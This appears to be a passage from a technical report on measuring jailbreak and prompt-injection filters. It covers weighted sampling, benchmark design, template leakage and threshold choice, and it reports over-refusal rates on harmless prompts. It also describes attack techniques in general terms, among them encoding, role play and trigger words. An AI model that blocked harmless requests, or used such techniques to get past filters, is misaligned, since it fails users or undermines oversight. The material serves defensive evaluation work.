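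Variants also make a set look larger than it is. The human-labelled part of *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) has 859 model responses, but the developers produced them by combining only 15 original prompts with 10 attacks and 12 systems. One unusual prompt therefore affects dozens of results. To account for this, evaluators should compute confidence intervals by resampling whole families of texts. Stranisci and colleagues resampled whole documents because sentences from the same web page tend to resemble one another.

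### A worked example with 100,000 requests

Suppose an operator runs both filters on 100,000 requests and can afford to have people label 2,000 of them. The filters conflict on 9,000 requests, and both pass 90,000. A simple random sample of 2,000 would contain about 180 conflicts. The operator instead draws 500 requests from each of the four combinations of pass and block verdicts, which yields 1,000 conflicts.

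A request's chance of selection is the number sampled from its group divided by the size of the group, and its weight is the inverse:

weight = (requests in the group) / (requests labelled in the group).

For requests that both filters flag, the chance is 500/1,000, or one half, so the weight is 2. Each labelled request in that group stands for itself and one other. All the numbers in this table are invented:

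| Outcome | Requests | Labelled | Weight | Harmful among the labelled | Estimated harmful | Estimated harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 1,000 | 500 | 2 | 400 | 800 | 200 |
| Only the rule-based filter flags | 4,000 | 500 | 8 | 50 | 400 | 3,600 |
| Only the learned filter flags | 5,000 | 500 | 10 | 150 | 1,500 | 3,500 |
| Neither flags | 90,000 | 500 | 180 | 2 | 360 | 89,640 |
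| Total | 100,000 | 2,000 | – | 602 | 3,060 | 96,940 |

The estimated number of harmful requests in each group is the number found times the group's weight. For the third group, that is 150 × 10 = 1,500. The rule-based filter flags the first two groups, so its recall is (800 + 400)/3,060, or 39.2%. The learned filter flags the first and third, so its recall is (800 + 1,500)/3,060, or 75.2%. The false-positive rates come from the last column in the same way.

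Without the weights, all of these rates would be badly wrong:

| Rate | From the raw sample | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, rule-based filter | 450/602 = 74.8% | 1,200/3,060 = 39.2% |
| Recall, learned filter | 550/602 = 91.4% | 2,300/3,060 = 75.2% |
| False-positive rate, rule-based filter | 550/1,398 = 39.3% | 3,800/96,940 = 3.9% |
| False-positive rate, learned filter | 450/1,398 = 32.2% | 3,700/96,940 = 3.8% |

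The raw false-positive rates are about ten times too high because the sample has far too many flagged requests. The raw recalls are also too high, because the sample has far too few of the requests that both filters passed.

The same columns show which filter is right more often when the two disagree. The learned filter is right when only the rule-based filter flags a harmless request (3,600 cases) and when only the learned filter flags a harmful one (1,500 cases). It is therefore right in 5,100 of the 9,000 conflicts, or 57%.

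Liu and colleagues had to make this kind of correction in their study of agent skills because their hand-labelled sample contained extra skills with scripts and extra examples of rare problems. In the sample, 38.7% of the skills were vulnerable, but the weighted estimate for the whole collection was 27.3%. For example, half of the sample came from one registry that held 64.4% of all the skills, so each skill from that registry received a source weight of 0.644/0.50, or 1.29.

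This correction doesn't work when the chances of selection are unknown. Alotaibi and Ahmed had people label 618 model responses without seeing the automatic grader's verdict. They chose 341 cases with split verdicts, 197 abstentions and 80 random cases with unanimous verdicts. They warn that their figures describe the sample and not the whole collection, which is the right way to report a set chosen mainly for its difficulty.

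### Why the requests that neither filter flags need labels

Labelling requests that both filters passed is dull work, and in the example 498 of the 500 are harmless. An operator could save a quarter of the budget by assuming that all 90,000 are harmless, but would then miss every double fault on a harmful input, like the request for frangipane. The estimated number of harmful requests would fall from 3,060 to 2,700, and the learned filter's recall would appear to be 85.2% instead of 75.2%. If the application blocks whatever either filter flags, the two filters' combined recall would appear to be 100% however many attacks got through. The true figure in the example is 2,700/3,060, or 88.2%.

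Medical researchers call this mistake discrepancy analysis. It involves comparing a new test with an established but imperfect one, and using a third test to settle only the cases where the first two disagree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that researchers typically advise against the method because its estimates are biased. The third test can correct errors only where the first two disagree, so any error they share stays in the data as a correct result.

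*Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* compares a new test for respiratory infections with another test. The two disagreed 86 times, and a third test matched the new one in 55 of those cases. The researchers didn't use the third test to change any results. They had run it only on disputed samples, and it could be wrong too. The same limits apply when an operator uses a language model to settle conflicts between two filters.

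*Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* examines medical screening trials that give patients two tests in series and don't establish everyone's true condition. The size of the bias depends partly on how common the disease is and partly on the chance that both tests miss the same case. Evaluations of filters can be biased for the same reasons, because attacks are rare in most traffic and filters often miss the same ones.

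Even with 500 labels, the estimate for the group that neither filter flags is still the weakest in the example. Finding two harmful requests in 500 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 44 to 1,290 harmful requests in the full 90,000. The learned filter's recall could therefore be anywhere from 58% to 84%, even if every other number in the table were exact.

Estimating a rare event precisely takes many labels. To estimate a share *p* to within 20% of its value, with 95% confidence, a plain random sample needs about

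*n* = 1.96² × (1 − *p*) / (0.2² × *p*)

texts. If *p* is 4.1%, that is about 2,200. If one text in a thousand is harmful, it is about 96,000, which few operators could afford.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, looked for a cheaper way to build an evaluation set. The Act, a European law, requires online platforms to report the "accuracy" of automated moderation but doesn't define the word. To show why the definition matters, they built a filter from ten keywords and ran it on about 1.7 million comments from news sites, of which about 100,000 were toxic. Nearly 95% of the filter's verdicts were correct (its accuracy), but it caught only 33% of the toxic comments (its recall). Accuracy was high because most comments were harmless and the filter passed them.

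Measuring that recall requires estimating how many toxic comments the filter passed. Wei and colleagues had a trained classifier score all the passed comments and divided them into equal-sized groups by score. They then simulated labelling a few comments from each group, estimated how much the labels varied, and used the remaining labels mainly on the groups with the most variation. The best version needed about half as many labels as a simple random sample. A poor classifier makes this method less efficient but doesn't bias the result, because people still supply the labels. The method also needs enough labels in each group, so adding more groups doesn't help when harmful texts are very rare.

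An operator with two filters already has scores from the learned one, and can use them to divide the requests that neither filter flags. The operator can also move labels between the four outcomes. For estimating how many harmful requests the traffic contains, the best allocation gives each group a number of labels proportional to

(requests in the group) × √(*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the share of the group that is harmful. In the example, this would assign about 1,190 of the 2,000 labels to the requests that neither filter flags, 480 to those that only the learned filter flags, 250 to those that only the rule-based filter flags, and 80 to those that both flag. The standard error of the estimated total would fall from about 280 requests to about 214. The price is fewer conflicts, about 730 instead of 1,000. Equal samples are the better choice for an operator who mainly wants to study the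 conflicts themselves.

### Writing items that traffic doesn't supply

A month of traffic may contain no examples of the kind of text the operator worries about. Published test sets show several ways to write such examples, though most were made to test one filter at a time or the language model itself.

Trigger words can come from counting instead of guesswork. For NotInject, Li and Liu ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and again in ordinary requests. They then calculated

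Δ*r*(*w*) = *R*(ordinary, *w*) − *R*(attacks, *w*),

where *R* is the word's rank and the most common word has rank 1. A word that ranks 40th in attacks and 4,000th in ordinary requests has a difference of 3,960 and becomes a candidate. GPT-4o-mini removed candidates that seemed irrelevant, and three people with security experience scored the rest. Li and Liu ended up with 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote the three groups of prompts, with one, two or three trigger words each, and people checked that all of them were harmless.

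This grading lets a tester see whether a filter flags more texts as the number of trigger words rises. But every item in NotInject is harmless, so the tester also needs a set of attacks.

CAPTURE puts trigger words into requests that suit a particular application. Each harmless prompt has an ordinary question, a linking phrase with a trigger word taken from NotInject, and a second harmless request. One example is a question about how Python functions work, followed by "Also, once that's obeyed," and a request for a function that prints a greeting backwards. "Obeyed" is unusual there, but nobody is trying to replace the application's instructions. An operator can build similar items from real users' questions.

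One filter, InjecGuard, flagged under 1% of the harmless prompts about Python but about 99% of those about shares or films. It also missed nearly all the attacks in five of the six domains, so it was wrong about almost everything in those five. Reversed labels would explain this pattern better than a weak filter would, so anyone who sees it should check the test before blaming the filter.

Matched pairs test whether a filter can recognise a small change that alters the right verdict. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote 250 safe questions, 25 of each of ten types:

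| Type of safe question | Example of the wording or topic |
|---|---|
| Words with a second, harmless meaning | executing a plan |
| Figures of speech | killing time |
| Harmless targets | killing weeds in a garden |
| Harmless settings | stealing a car in a video game |
| Definitions | what armed robbery is |
| Real discrimination, nonsense group | why white grapes shouldn't have children |
| Nonsense discrimination, real group | why a group of people can't travel through time |
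| Historical events | what happened on the Trail of Tears |
| Privacy of public figures or bodies | the address of the White House |
| Privacy of fictional characters | a film spy's password |

They then made 200 unsafe questions by editing the safe ones as little as possible. For example, a question about killing a Python process becomes unsafe when a person replaces the program. There are fewer unsafe questions than safe ones because, in the types about discrimination and privacy, one unsafe question serves as the contrast for two safe ones.

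Röttger and colleagues used the questions to test whether language models refuse too much, but the design works equally well for testing filters. Strict scoring counts a pair only if the filter gets both members right. A word list that flags both members of every pair would be right on half the single questions but on none of the pairs. In the kitchen example, carrot cake with and without walnuts is such a pair, and the rule on the letters "nut" fails it.

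### Crossing harm with attack technique

A request can be harmful without any disguise, and a disguised request can be harmless. BELLS, a benchmark for filters from 2025, therefore arranged its prompts in a grid. One side was the severity of harm (harmless, borderline or harmful), and the other was whether the prompt asked directly or used a jailbreak. A simple version has four cells:

| | Asked directly | Placed inside an attack technique |
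|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | measures false alarms on plain content | measures whether the technique alone triggers a flag |
| Harmful request | measures recognition of the harm | measures recognition of the harm through a disguise |

An encoded recipe for hot chocolate belongs in the top right cell. Whether flagging it is a mistake depends on the policy, since an operator may want to block all encoded text. Even a mistaken flag may do little damage, because people rarely encode requests for recipes. The cell is still useful for understanding a filter, because a classifier that flags encoded recipes as often as encoded attacks has learned to recognise encoding but not to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

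Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, rebuilt the benchmark and tested 33 filters and general language models used as filters. They started from 720 prompts, 620 harmful and 100 harmless, and made nine variants of each. Eight variants each used a different attack technique, and the ninth used one of five psychological techniques, such as role play. Of the 6,480 variants, 74 translations into less common languages failed a quality check. The first eight techniques were therefore applied to almost exactly the same prompts, so differences between their results are unlikely to come from some having easier requests. Each psychological technique was applied to only some of the prompts, so those results are harder to compare.

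They left out attacks that an algorithm optimises against a particular language model, because a filter should block a dangerous prompt whether or not it works on that model. They also left out borderline content, which makes the labels more reliable but probably removes many of the inputs on which filters would conflict. An operator building an evaluation set from conflicting verdicts should keep borderline texts and label them separately.

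In most categories of harm, about 30% of Waibl and colleagues' direct prompts were handwritten, 40% came from existing collections and 30% came from a language model. They then paraphrased the generated prompts to hide the model's style, which a filter might otherwise learn or recognise.

The two versions of the benchmark led to different conclusions. In BELLS, general language models that were asked whether a question was harmful did better than commercial filters. In BELLS-O, the best specialised filters matched the best general models on direct harmful content, with detection rates of 93–96%. Both the prompts and the filters had changed, so the comparison doesn't show which change accounts for the difference.

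### Varying seed prompts from a written specification

A policy can also serve as a specification in which every sentence needs at least one test. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) tried this in October with the safety documents for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They found 56 claims about the models' behaviour, 29 of which could be tested by sending prompts. An existing benchmark had a suitable prompt for only 17 of the 29. A set can therefore have hundreds of prompts in the right category and still leave parts of a policy untested.

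They then generated variants of 97 prompts automatically, using seven kinds of edit: replacing words with synonyms, adding an adjective or adverb, deleting one, changing first person to third, changing third person to first, paraphrasing, and replacing the group of people mentioned. A program rejected variants that were ungrammatical, unnatural, too far from the original in meaning or almost identical to it. It also recorded every edit between an original and its variant, which makes it easy to keep an original and all its variants in the same split.

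The automatic checks were not enough. Automatic judges found 312 cases in which a model refused the original prompt but appeared to comply with a variant. Human reviewers confirmed that the variant kept the harmful purpose and that the model had really complied in only 19 of them (6.1%).

A small edit to a test input can change the correct verdict. For example, if a kitchen's policy allows requests for nut-free marzipan but not for ordinary marzipan, deleting "nut-free" turns an allowed request into a forbidden one. A person therefore has to label each variant afresh instead of copying the original's label.

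### What China's national standard requires

For operators in China, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025) sets a minimum for much of this material. The Standardization Administration of China published it in 2025, and it took effect on November 1 of that year. It mainly concerns services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated it into English.

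The standard requires providers to check what users enter with keywords, classification models and other means. Classification models are what this report calls learned filters. An appendix "for reference" describes how to assess a service:

| Component | Minimum size | Coverage | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords | 17 types of risk | weekly |
| Classification models | – | all 31 types of risk | – |
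| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 17 types of risk, at least 20 questions each | monthly |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | 13 subjects, at least 20 questions each | monthly |

The keywords must cover 17 types of risk: eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert the state or promotion of violence, and nine kinds of discrimination. Each kind of content needs at least 200 keywords and each kind of discrimination at least 100, for a minimum of 2,500. Providers can choose how to distribute the remaining 7,500.

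The classification models must cover 14 further risks, including violations of privacy and intellectual property. An operator who builds a set of conflicts from such a system should limit the set to the 17 risks that both filters are supposed to cover.

The questions that a model should not refuse are a sensible safeguard against overblocking. They cover subjects such as China's political system, history, culture and geography, and gender, age, occupation and health. A keyword list is likely to flag harmless questions on these topics. A service passes if it refuses at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer.

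Testers need to draw only 300 questions from each bank. If a service refuses 15 of 300 harmless questions (5%), its true refusal rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. The test also scores the model's refusals, not the separate verdicts of the keyword list and the classifier. An operator could learn much more from the same questions by running both filters on them and recording each verdict. In its introduction, CSET questions how enforceable the stricter parts of the standard are, given how quickly Chinese companies release new models.

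### Renewing the set as filters change

Whether a text produces a conflict depends on which two filters are compared. Once the kitchen's developer adds "marzipan" to the rules, both filters judge that request correctly and it is no longer a conflict. Its label doesn't change, because the label depends only on the policy. An operator who changes a filter can therefore keep the labelled texts and run the new version on them.

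The weights also remain valid, since they depend on how the operator drew the texts and not on the new filter. They still describe the original 100,000 requests. But the estimates become less precise, because the operator oversampled the old filters' conflicts. If a new version of the learned filter flags one more harmless text from the group that neither old filter flagged, that text's weight of 180 raises the estimated false-positive rate from 3.8% to 4.0%. An operator should then run both current filters on recent traffic and draw a fresh sample from the new outcomes.

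New types of attack are another reason to renew the set. MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 added two attacks after its human-labelled set was frozen. That set therefore has no examples of either attack, and no one had used it to check the automatic judges' verdicts on them.

Missed attacks are useful for training, but a text used to train a detector can no longer fairly test it. In *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE*, Chen, Aranda and colleagues (2026) therefore set aside an evaluation set before they vary or generate any prompts. Their system then repeatedly produces new attack prompts, finds those that the current detector misses, adds them to the training data and retrains the detector. The evaluation set stays outside this loop, so any improvement on it must come from something more general than training on the same texts.

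A loop that adds only missed attacks could teach a classifier to flag too much. The abstract of an October 2026 conference talk, SecWest's *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, describes a loop that also feeds back legitimate prompts that the filter wrongly blocked. A new version is deployed only if recall doesn't fall and false positives stay within a set limit. The abstract gives no figures, but the rule is sound as long as the test can measure both rates well enough. In the worked example, with a limit of 4%, whether the new version passed would depend on that single text with a weight of 180.

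An operator can apply the same condition to rule changes, because a new regular expression can raise the false-positive rate as much as a retrained classifier can. If one part of the test set stays fixed, the operator can compare each new version with earlier ones. A second part, drawn from recent traffic, covers new kinds of input from users and attackers.

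## How such an evaluation set can mislead

An operator can sample and label texts carefully and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found several faults of this kind in their own test of CASCADE. They published every decision, so readers can measure the size of each fault.

### Templates that give away the label

Fixed templates make it easy to turn one test text into several. In CASCADE's collection of 5,000 texts, 3,281 (65.6%) consist of one of five fixed openings followed by another text, which nearly always appears in the collection on its own as well. The opening alone identifies the label of these texts, because four of the openings contain attack phrases and appear only with malicious texts, while the fifth is neutral and appears only with benign ones.

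To find out how much this matters, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş scored a rule that checks only the opening and flags the four malicious ones:

| | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that checks only the opening | 72.8% | 100% | 81.1% |
| CASCADE's rule engine (93 expressions) | 61.1% | 95.9% | 71.1% |

The first rule would be useless on real traffic, yet it beats the rule engine on every measure.

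They also compared the verdicts on each text alone and inside a template:

| | Flagged alone | Flagged in a template |
|---|---|---|
| Benign texts, rule engine | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Benign texts, pipeline | 21.2% | 3.2% |
| Malicious texts, rule engine | 42.6% | 67.6% |
| Malicious texts, pipeline | 86.0% | 98.0% |

Some of the rise on malicious texts is legitimate because the template adds an attack phrase, but the test then measures whether a filter detects that phrase, not the text after it. On distinct texts outside the templates, the pipeline has a recall of 85.8% and a false-positive rate of 21.1%, much worse than the 94.8% and 11.7% for the whole collection.

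The templates also lower the measured conflict rate. Among malicious texts that don't use the templates, the rule engine flags 43.5% and the pipeline flags 85.8%, so the two conflict on at least 42% of these texts. The conflict rate across the whole collection is 36.6%.

Evaluators can keep using templates if they choose neutral ones, apply the same ones to harmful and harmless texts, and record which original each text came from. They should also report results separately for texts outside the templates, and include a baseline that checks only the template.

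### Collections that a classifier can recognise

The source of a text can reveal its label even without a template. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 public collections, of which six were entirely malicious and five entirely benign. One of the benign collections consists of emails from the company Enron, so a classifier could learn that anything formatted like those emails is harmless.

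Fomin trained simple classifiers to distinguish malicious prompts from benign ones, using the numbers that a language model computes internally while it processes a prompt. He measured their performance by AUC, the probability that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random benign one. For one model, AUC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same collections, but 0.912 when the classifiers were tested on each collection after training only on the others. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

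A separate classifier could identify which collection a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, so recognition of the source is a plausible cause of the gap. The evidence is incomplete, however, because removing the 14 most suspicious features barely changed AUC. Seven standard training methods also failed to close the gap. For now, the remedy is to test on whole collections that the classifier has never encountered. This can still overestimate performance if the collections were all made in similar ways.

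Overlap with a filter's own reference material is harder to detect. CASCADE's pipeline compares each input with 561 distinct reference texts, 412 of which appear word for word in the test collection. Among malicious texts without a template, recall was 92.4% on those shared with the reference set and 83.2% on the rest. Yet when Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş removed all the overlapping records, recall rose slightly and the false-positive rate fell from 11.7% to 9.9%. Most of those records were texts without a template, which are the hardest for the pipeline, so removing them could hide the advantage the overlap gave. Evaluators should therefore check for overlap within groups of similar difficulty.

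### What counts as a flag

The convention for counting referrals changes every result for CASCADE's pipeline:

| | Referrals count as flags | Only denials count as flags |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 11.70% | 1.51% |
| Recall | 94.77% | 0.80% |
| Disagreement with the rule engine | 29.5% | 43.3–45.3% |

Neither column shows that the pipeline refers 68.5% of all texts to a person. Quoting the recall from the first column alongside the false-positive rate from the second would be misleading, because the pipeline does not achieve both at once.

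Two different systems can also get the same score. Adding a review model turned 1,492 referrals into denials, but if referrals count as flags, the pipeline's recall and false-positive rate stay the same. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş recommend reporting the number of inputs that received each verdict, along with the precision of the denials, which was 54.9% without the review model and 95.3% with it.

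The report should also include the reviewer's errors. Lan and colleagues paired three first-stage classifiers with GPT-5.5 as the reviewer. To miss at most 1% of attacks, each classifier had to refer more than 91.8% of inputs to the reviewer. The combined systems still blocked 41–46% of harmless inputs, because the researchers had set the reviewer's threshold low enough to catch every attack in their calibration data. At that threshold, the reviewer flagged 98.6% of the harmless inputs in the same data.

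### Verdicts that depend on the order of requests

CASCADE's collection contains 1,120 groups of identical texts, and the pipeline without a review model gave different verdicts within 13 of them. In all 13, the text with the odd verdict was among the first 48 in the run. For example, the pipeline denied twelve malicious texts early on but only referred them when they appeared again.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş traced this to a component that sets the thresholds for each request. During a warm-up period, 50 requests by default, it supplies different thresholds. The pipeline denied 24 texts because of their scores, all during this period. These account for most of its 28 correct denials, so the recall of 0.80% mainly describes the start of the run.

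The researchers could confirm the problem from their records only because the collection happened to contain duplicates. An evaluator can include duplicates on purpose, run the set in several orders, and record the threshold used for each verdict.

### A checklist for reporting results

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş list ten things that an evaluation of a multi-stage filter should report:

1. How each verdict counts towards flag or pass, and how many inputs received each verdict.
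2. The share of inputs referred, and the precision of the denials.
3. Where the texts came from, with separate results for each origin.
4. The score of a baseline that uses only templates or other traces of how the set was made.
5. The original behind each derived text, with the verdicts on both.
6. Duplicates and overlap with the filter's training or reference texts, with results recalculated without them.
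7. Evidence that the versions under comparison share the parts they are supposed to share, and that each stage receives the right input.
8. Whether earlier requests can affect later verdicts.
9. Every individual decision, with its score and threshold.
10. How the developers chose the thresholds, and on what data.

The ninth item would have made it unnecessary to infer the threshold above which CASCADE refers a text. The code contains four candidate values, and the deployment files set one that the records contradict. The researchers inferred the real value, 0.36, from the way the program moves certain scores to exactly 0.05 or 0.02 below the threshold: 158 texts scored exactly 0.31 and 88 scored exactly 0.34.

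The list comes from a study of a single system. It has no item on statistical uncertainty or on whether the labels are correct, although the researchers found at least one mislabelled text in their own collection.

### Thresholds that do not carry over

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, put the decision model Jev in front of a small language model. Jev gave each of 970 prompts a probability of being harmful, and the system blocked prompts at or above a threshold. The table shows the results at two thresholds:

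| Prompts | Average score | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.765 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (520 harmful) | 0.98 | 0.4% answered | about 0.8% answered |
| XSTest, unsafe (200) | 0.87 | 7.5% answered | 14.5% answered |
| XSTest, safe (250) | 0.14 | 10.8% refused | 4.0% refused |

The higher threshold nearly doubles the share of XSTest's unsafe prompts that the model answers. An operator who tested harmful prompts only from AdvBench would miss this increase, because the share answered there hardly changes.

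A threshold may perform differently even on other prompts from the same set. The researchers used 60% of the prompts to choose a threshold at which the system refused at most 10% of the safe ones. On the remaining 40%, it refused 14 of 100 safe prompts. The 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 22%, so chance could explain the excess, but an operator with a strict limit should leave some margin.

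The differences are larger when the type of attack changes. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set the threshold of each of three prompt-injection detectors to flag about 1% of the harmless texts in one collection, then used the same thresholds on other collections. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the collection. Lan and colleagues found that Jev missed 64.9% of prompt injections at the 0.50 threshold that had worked so well on AdvBench, though it had to answer a different question for prompt injections.

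Operators should choose thresholds on data that resembles their own traffic and report results for each collection separately. A pooled average mostly reflects the largest collection. In the data Lan and colleagues used, 86% of the attacks came from BIPIA.

### Obvious cues and near-duplicates

AdvBench is easy for Jev partly because its prompts are blunt. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026), a paper from the data-labelling company Labelbox, examined the most frequent words and phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench, another widely used set of harmful requests. Openly alarming expressions such as "steal" and "without getting caught" dominated. Golchin and Wetter argue that real attackers rarely announce their purpose like this. Their word counts cannot prove that, but it is consistent with the attackers' prompt logs that Talos collected, in which the most common tactic was to claim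 to have permission.

A set like this can make a word list look much better than it would be in practice. It may also contain few conflicts, because a word list and a classifier for harmful content can both flag the same blunt prompts. A simple check is to run a short list of alarming words as a baseline. If the list scores nearly as well as the filter under test, the set mostly measures how filters respond to those words. Matched pairs such as those in XSTest also help.

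The prompts also repeat one another. Golchin and Wetter measured the similarity of every pair within a set and found that over 45% of AdvBench's prompts were near-identical to another at a cut-off of 0.95. At a looser cut-off of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school maths problems. HarmBench was much less repetitive, with 16% duplicated at that cut-off. A filter that catches one version of a repeated request will probably catch the others, so AdvBench's 520 prompts provide much less evidence than 520 distinct prompts would. Evaluators can give each group of near-duplicates the weight of one prompt.

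### Sets made only of conflicts

If every text in a set is one on which two filters disagreed, exactly one of them is wrong each time. Their error rates on that set must add up to 100%, however good they are. The invented traffic from the previous section, with 9,000 conflicts among 100,000 requests, shows how misleading this is. The table adds three imaginary filters that had no part in choosing the texts:

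| Filter | Wrong on all traffic | Wrong on the conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based filter | 5.7% | 56.7% |
| Learned filter | 4.5% | 43.3% |
| New filter A: same verdicts as the learned filter | 4.5% | 43.3% |
| New filter B: errors unrelated to either filter's | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| New filter C: wrong only where the first two agree | 7.3% | 0% |

Filter A is the best of the three new filters on real traffic, but it looks by far the worst on the conflicts. Filter C is the worst on real traffic but looks perfect on the conflicts. A set of conflicts between two filters therefore mainly shows how closely a third filter resembles one of them.

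The audit by Stranisci and colleagues has the same problem. Their hand-labelled sample contained extra disagreements, so the filters' flags may be right more often in the whole collection.

Weighting corrects the rates if the sample also includes texts on which the filters agreed. But studying a new filter's weaknesses requires a fresh sample of conflicts involving that filter.

### Labels on which people disagree

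Filters often conflict on borderline texts, and people may disagree about those texts too. In the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, the two students disagreed on 15% of the 500 sentences, and their kappa was 0.46. These figures cover the whole sample, so they don't show whether the students disagreed more often on sentences where the filters conflicted.

When two annotators disagree on 15% of texts, a filter that matches one annotator's labels on 90% of the texts could match the other's on anywhere from 75% to 95%. A difference of a few points between two filters may then depend on who supplied the labels. Stranisci and colleagues note that two annotators are too few to capture how judgements of harm vary between cultures and groups. Evaluators can recruit more annotators and report each filter's score against each person's labels as well as against the majority.

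Automatic labels have errors too. Cognetti and Krishnamachari counted a harmful prompt as answered if the response contained none of 14 typical refusal phrases. One of the researchers checked 40 responses counted as answered and found that 6 were safe. Because the sample was small, the interval for that error rate is wide, about 7% to 29%.

### Estimating error rates without labels

Labels are expensive, so an operator might hope to estimate error rates from the filters' verdicts alone. *Statistical Estimation of Malware Detection Metrics in the Absence of Ground Truth* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2018) tests this approach on about 9.4 million files, each scanned by 47 antivirus programs.

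Their simplest estimate treats the majority vote as the truth. A program's false-positive rate is then the share of files passed by the majority that this program flags. A second method allows for mistakes by the majority. Let *v* be the share of files that the majority flags, *h* the probability that it flags a malicious file, and *f* the probability that it flags a harmless one. The share *s* of files that are malicious satisfies

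*v* = *s* × *h* + (1 − *s*) × *f*, so *s* = (*v* − *f*) / (*h* − *f*).

If the majority flags 30% of files, catches 95% of malicious ones and flags 10% of harmless ones, about 23.5% of the files are malicious. The researchers estimated *h* and *f* by simulation from the programs' apparent error rates, then corrected those error rates in a similar way.

Kaspersky's estimated false-positive rate rose from 5.8% with four popular programs in the vote to 18.7% with all 47. Du and colleagues treat the second figure as close to the truth, but nobody had examined the files. Kaspersky may have detected malware that most of the other programs missed, and the method would count those detections as false alarms.

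Such a method cannot work with only two filters unless it has further information. The filters' verdicts produce four counts, but only three are independent because the four must add up to the total. There are five unknowns: the share of harmful inputs, two recalls and two false-positive rates. Many combinations of these therefore fit the same counts. Three filters produce seven independent numbers, which matches the number of unknowns only if the filters' errors are independent.

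Du and colleagues make that assumption, and they also assume that each program is equally likely to err on every harmless file and on every malicious one. In simulations, they found the second assumption fairly safe to relax. The independence assumption is doubtful for prompt filters, since CASCADE's rule engine and pipeline missed the same attacks far more often than independence would predict. If most filters miss an attack, the estimate counts an error against the one filter that catches it. These estimates can help an operator decide which inputs to label first, but they can't replace the labels.

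### Small samples

One of the guard models that Lek and colleagues tested, Granite Guardian, flagged 12 of the 113 harmless prompts with three trigger words, or 10.6%. Another 113 prompts of the same kind would probably give a somewhat different result. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, is

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

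where *p* is the measured share, *n* the number of prompts and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.106 and *n* = 113, it runs from about 6.2% to 17.6%.

With one trigger word, the model flagged 2 of 113 prompts, which gives an interval of 0.5% to 6.2%. The two intervals barely touch, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole increase. Even a filter that flags none of 113 prompts could have an underlying false-positive rate of up to about 3.3%. Narrowing the interval around 10.6% to two percentage points on either side would take about 910 prompts.

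The Wilson formula assumes that the texts are independent, but variants of the same text are not. CASCADE's 5,000 texts come from at most 1,286 originals. For the rule engine's false-positive rate of 6.0%, the Wilson interval is 5.0% to 7.4%. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş resampled whole groups of related texts instead, the interval widened to 4.0% to 8.2%.
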